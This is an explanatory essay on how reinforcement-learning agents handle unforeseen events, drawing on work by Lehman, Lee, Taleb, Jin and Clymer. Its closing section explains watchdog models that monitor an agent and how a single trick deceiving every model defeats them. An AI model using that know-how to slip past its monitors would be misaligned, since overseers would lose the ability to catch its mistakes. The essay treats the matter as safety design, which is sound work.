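Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, and rules for what follows each action and what reward it brings. Lehman and colleagues call this a closed world, because it assumes that the agent will work in the world it trained in and that this world will never change.

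They object that such a description leaves out much of what happens over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 50,000 that lies 1,000 steps ahead counts about as much as a loss of 2 now. Methods that maximize the average reward per step don't discount later losses, but their theory often assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Dividing experience into episodes also hides slow damage. If driving fast gradually wears out the hospital robot's motors, the wear hardly affects the return of any single delivery.

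Lehman and colleagues also considered the usual treatment of risk too limited. An agent that optimizes only for averages treats a taxi that arrives in 40 minutes, give or take 5, the same as one that arrives in 40 minutes, give or take 20. An objective such as CVaR (conditional value at risk) accounts for the difference, but the designers still choose the rewards, the measure of risk and the training situations, so the agent manages only the risks they anticipated. Training a single agent also doesn't show what happens when many copies face the same event. They gave the example of hundreds of self-driving cars that all fail on the same day in the same rare weather. Eleven months later, the San Francisco blackout stalled Waymo's cars in much the same way.

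The remaining criticism is of assumptions that researchers seldom state. One is that a neural network will respond sensibly to inputs unlike its training data. Suppose an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, and it finds an unknown species whose cap measurements are typical of edible ones. The network will probably treat it as food, but a sensible forager would leave it alone. Another assumption is that the learning algorithm never needs to change. When researchers discovered that deep Q-learning overestimates returns, they had to write a corrected version, because an agent running the old one could not have fixed its own algorithm.

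Researchers have loosened many of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues reply that the new versions still require someone to specify how the world might vary. A robust Markov decision process needs a set of possible probabilities. Meta-learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to the next one, needs a distribution of tasks. After enough practice, such an agent can do well by recognizing which familiar kind of task it faces and applying a solution it already has, and its training doesn't reward it for coping with unfamiliar kinds.

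### When optimization makes matters worse

Optimizing against foreseen dangers can increase exposure to unforeseen ones. Suppose an agent that decides how much fuel an airliner carries is trained only on flights that arrive on schedule. Spare fuel adds weight and is never needed on these flights, so the agent learns not to carry it. The plane becomes slightly cheaper to fly on ordinary days but has no spare fuel if an airport closes. Lehman and colleagues see a similar pattern in the mortgage crisis of 2007, when financial models were built on the assumption that risky loans would not default together, and lenders exploited that assumption as far as they could.

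They support this claim with examples and a diagram, not an experiment. Ghosh and colleagues' maze agents provide some experimental evidence, since further practice on 50 levels made them worse at new ones. But CoinRun agents that trained on thousands of levels became better at new ones, so the effect isn't inevitable. It seems most likely where safety depends on a margin that training never rewards.

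### Evolution as a model

Lehman and colleagues look to biological evolution for a better approach. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the North American Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships. They outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes, although they had evolved without any exposure to the Great Lakes.

Lehman and colleagues call the usual method in machine learning "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect as many situations as they can, imagine some more, train one policy on all of them and release it. Evolution instead works by "diversify-and-filter". It produces many ways of living, each in effect a bet on the future, and eliminates the bets that fail. In their account, this produces robust organisms because selection continues over vast periods, new variants keep appearing, and each species' adaptations create surprises for others. Any part of an organism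 can also change, including how it learns.

The comparison makes evolution look better than it is, because we mostly notice the species that survived. Ballast tanks presumably also carried many species that died on arrival. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years before they went extinct, so a long record of survival doesn't guarantee a species' future any more than it guarantees a turkey's. Filtering also protects the population but not its individual members. If a hospital bought ten different robots and kept the ones that injured nobody, its fleet would improve, but patients would be injured in the process.

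A simulator could do the filtering more safely. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different policies that all do well in ordinary conditions, then discarding those that fail on unusual test cases. Someone would still have to supply those cases. Another of their suggestions avoids this by training competing language models on text in the order in which people wrote it. Models trained on text up to 2019, for example, would next encounter text about the pandemic, a surprise no designer had to invent. Lehman and colleagues did not test either idea.

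### Can every event have a probability?

Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman wrote that "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". A person who refuses to name a probability still has to act, and someone who sends a robot down a corridor at full speed is behaving as if a fall were unlikely. Bayesians conclude that it is better to choose the number deliberately. Cohen and Hutter's idealized agent is close to the most extreme version of this view.

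But Friedman's claim covers only *conceivable* events. Lehman and colleagues ask how a caveman with no concept of a computer could have estimated the year someone would invent the graphics chip. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem only by considering more possible worlds than any real computer could handle. For an agent with limited computing power, it makes little practical difference whether an unimagined event has a probability in principle.

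### A turkey that can read

A second reply is that modern AI systems are not in the turkey's position. A language model has learned from accounts of floods, bank failures and blackouts, and probably from Knight's own work, so it can know about disasters it has never experienced. Lehman and colleagues accept that such models may have learned something about unforeseen events, and suggest using them to invent unusual training situations for other agents. For example, a language model asked what could go wrong in a hospital corridor would very likely mention a wet floor.

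This reply works best for surprises that are new to the agent but familiar to people, such as dark traffic lights and closed freeway lanes, and is weaker for events that are new to everyone. Knowing about a danger does not guarantee acting on it. A model that can explain why wet floors are slippery might still drive a robot too fast if its training had rewarded only speed. Lehman and colleagues add that reasoning can help an agent overlook uncertainty as easily as deal with it. However, their evidence that language models are fragile dates from 2024 or earlier. By the time they published, models had begun to solve the ARC puzzles, one of their main examples.

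One possible test is to train a driving policy only in the United States and then use it in the United Kingdom without further training. In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues called this "exceedingly ambitious", though human drivers regularly make the switch. Companies have since brought automated driving to Europe, but not in a way that settles whether a policy can make the switch without further training.

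Uber and the London-based company Wayve launched the city's first self-driving taxi service in September 2026, and it has a person at the wheel ready to intervene, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). The American company Waymo planned to map the streets and test with specialist drivers before its launch in Germany, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

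Tesla may have come closer. In November 2026, Finland recognized a provisional Dutch approval of the company's Assisted Driving system and allowed its immediate use (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). But the system assists a human driver, and Finns drive on the right, as Americans do. The approval also does not show how much European driving the system had learned from. Tesla was still seeking approval in the UK (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*).

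These launches neither confirm nor refute what Lehman and colleagues wrote, because a careful company would probably map the streets and test on them even if its system could manage without local training. The example is also easier than true Knightian uncertainty, since it is well known that the British drive on the left. An American visitor copes largely because somebody has told her which side to drive on, which counts in favour of agents that can learn from text.

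### Black swans in an unchanging world

Lehman and colleagues attribute unforeseen events mainly to a world that keeps changing. In the rival account by Lee and colleagues, people's misjudgments can produce black swans even in an unchanging world. Their formal definition has two conditions. Let $R$ be the true reward for taking a certain harmful action in a certain situation, and $P$ the true probability that this combination occurs. If people perceive these as $R'$ and $P'$, the combination is a black swan when

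$$R' - R > C \qquad \text{and} \qquad P' = 0 \ \text{ although } \ 0 < P < \varepsilon$$

where $C$ is a large number and $\varepsilon$ a small one. People think the event is impossible when it is only rare, and they also think it far less harmful than it is.

In the task with the 1-in-10,000 disaster, suppose the designers think the disaster is impossible and also underestimate its loss as 1,000 instead of 50,000. They value the risky action at 1, although its true average is −4. Correcting only the size of the loss doesn't change their estimate, because they multiply the loss by a probability of zero. If they correct only the probability, their estimate falls to 0.9, so they still take the risk. They have to correct both mistakes to see that the safe action is better.

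Lee and colleagues also describe the death of Victor Prather, who tested a spacesuit on a balloon flight to 113,720 feet in 1961. The suit worked, and the balloon came down in the ocean as planned. Prather then opened his faceplate to breathe fresh air and slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line. The suit flooded, and he drowned. The sea had not changed, but the planners had treated the open faceplate as a minor detail.

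As an agent gathers experience, its estimate of a policy's value approaches the policy's value in the *perceived* world. The main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the gap between that value and the real one stays above a fixed minimum however much experience the agent gathers, so more data can make the agent more confident in a wrong estimate. This minimum gap is larger if people misjudge losses more badly or if black swans are more probable.

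The theorem assumes that the agent misperceives new data in the same way as old data. A hospital robot whose software recorded every fall as a sensor fault would fit this assumption, and would still value its fast policy at 80 after any number of falls. An agent that recorded its losses correctly would not fit, because its first disaster would appear in the data. The turkey does not fit either, because its records were accurate, even though they contained no slaughter.

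Lee and colleagues keep the first two of Taleb's attributes, surprise and extreme impact, but drop the explanations people construct afterwards. They also assume that the event has a true probability and that the perceived problem contains the same situations and actions as the real one. They add any situation that people cannot perceive to the perceived problem with a probability of zero, but only someone who already knows about the situation could do that. The definition can therefore help people analyse past accidents, but it is little help in identifying future ones.

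People don't always underestimate rare losses, either. In Lee and colleagues' own insurance example, most people pay more than the average loss to insure against a rare one, rather than treating it as impossible.

### Changing the exposure

An agent may be able to limit the harm from an event it cannot predict. Assuming the worst is a poor way to do this. Lee and colleagues warn that a set of possible worlds wide enough to include black swans would make an agent absurdly cautious, like a person who never deposits a check because any bank might fail.

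Taleb argues that exposure matters more than knowledge. A debt-free investor can survive being very wrong about the market, while one who has borrowed heavily can lose everything by being slightly wrong. He calls decisions that depend on the size of the outcome and involve fat-tailed quantities the "fourth quadrant". For these decisions, he advises changing the exposure so that extreme outcomes matter less, which he calls "clipping tails".

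In the disaster task, where the possible loss was 50,000, the rule of three required 150,000 clean trials to justify the risky action. If something limits the loss to 100, the action is worth taking as long as disasters happen less than once in 100 trials, and 300 clean trials are enough to support that. Nobody needs to know what the disaster is, as long as they know the loss cannot exceed 100.

Taleb also prefers redundancy to optimization. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs had 24 times its average transaction volume, and he asks whether 29 times would have broken the system. He distrusts stress tests because they usually imitate past events, and in his economic data, past extremes did not predict later ones.

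For a deployed agent, the limit has to hold whatever the policy does. A hospital could fit its robot with a device that keeps it below walking pace, and a company could deny a programming agent permission to delete backups. Such limits can make an agent less useful on ordinary days. They also have to cover the fleet's combined losses, since 1,000 robots that can each lose 100 could together lose 100,000 in a single power cut. Harm can still happen in other ways, as when Waymo's stopped cars delayed an ambulance. Taleb's evidence comes mainly from finance, and he did not test his advice on learning agents.

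### Learning from shocks

Taleb later coined the word *antifragile* for things that gain from shocks instead of merely withstanding them. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI safety should aim for this property. They start from the shortfall, which is how much worse a system's policy performs than the best possible one. Each time developers learn of a new danger, they can revise their picture of the world and retrain the system. If $\Delta_t$ is the average shortfall of its policies under the version numbered $t$, the overall average after $T$ versions is

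$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t$$

Jin and Lee call the system antifragile if this average falls over time and fragile if it rises. Shortfalls of 20, 10 and 6 would give averages of 20, 15 and 12, so that system would be antifragile.

This is a looser idea than Taleb's, because the average can fall without any shocks. It is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the best possible policy in the real world. Jin and Lee therefore allow a comparison based on the best model that developers can build, but that model leaves out whatever the developers have not imagined. For example, a turkey could have counted as antifragile for its first 1,000 days if its shortfall was measured by its errors in predicting breakfast.

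The proposal would require developers to keep testing an agent after release. They would monitor it, expose it to rare events in simulations or other settings where it can recover, and update their picture of the world after each discovery. Jin and Lee cite projects in which people repeatedly searched for inputs that defeated a model, and developers used those inputs to improve it. They consider these only partial examples, and say that finding methods to shrink the shortfall systematically remains an open problem. Similarly, Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defense in Go made attacks require more resources, but new attacks still succeeded. The approach also works only if the agent and the people around it survive the early shocks.

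### Surviving a failure

Engineers often assume that parts will fail and design a machine so that a single failure won't cause a disaster. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle, called fault tolerance, to AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The paper gives the example of a brake cable that snaps too rarely for testing to reveal the problem, but will snap in some car once the manufacturer has sold enough cars. The manufacturer can give each wheel an independent brake so that the driver can still stop.

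Developers could have two watchdog models check everything an agent does, so that a mistake would get through only if all three models failed at once. If each fails independently on one input in 1,000, they fail together on one in a billion. But if one input in 100,000 defeats all three, joint failures are about 10,000 times as common.

The safeguards therefore have to fail for different reasons. Clymer and colleagues suggest training the watchdogs on different data and monitoring how often individual models fail. They also recommend expanding an agent's use in stages, so that a rise in individual failures serves as a warning. Shared failures may come without warning. To argue that they are unlikely, developers have to list what could cause them, such as similar training data or a trick that deceives every model. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether such a list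 is complete, and they did not test the design.

Fault tolerance still requires developers to imagine events, but only those that could defeat every safeguard at once. Some safeguards respond to the harm itself, whatever its cause. A switch that stops the hospital robot's wheels when the robot begins to tip doesn't rely on the camera or the policy, and it reacts the same way whether the cause is water, spilled oil or something nobody has thought of.
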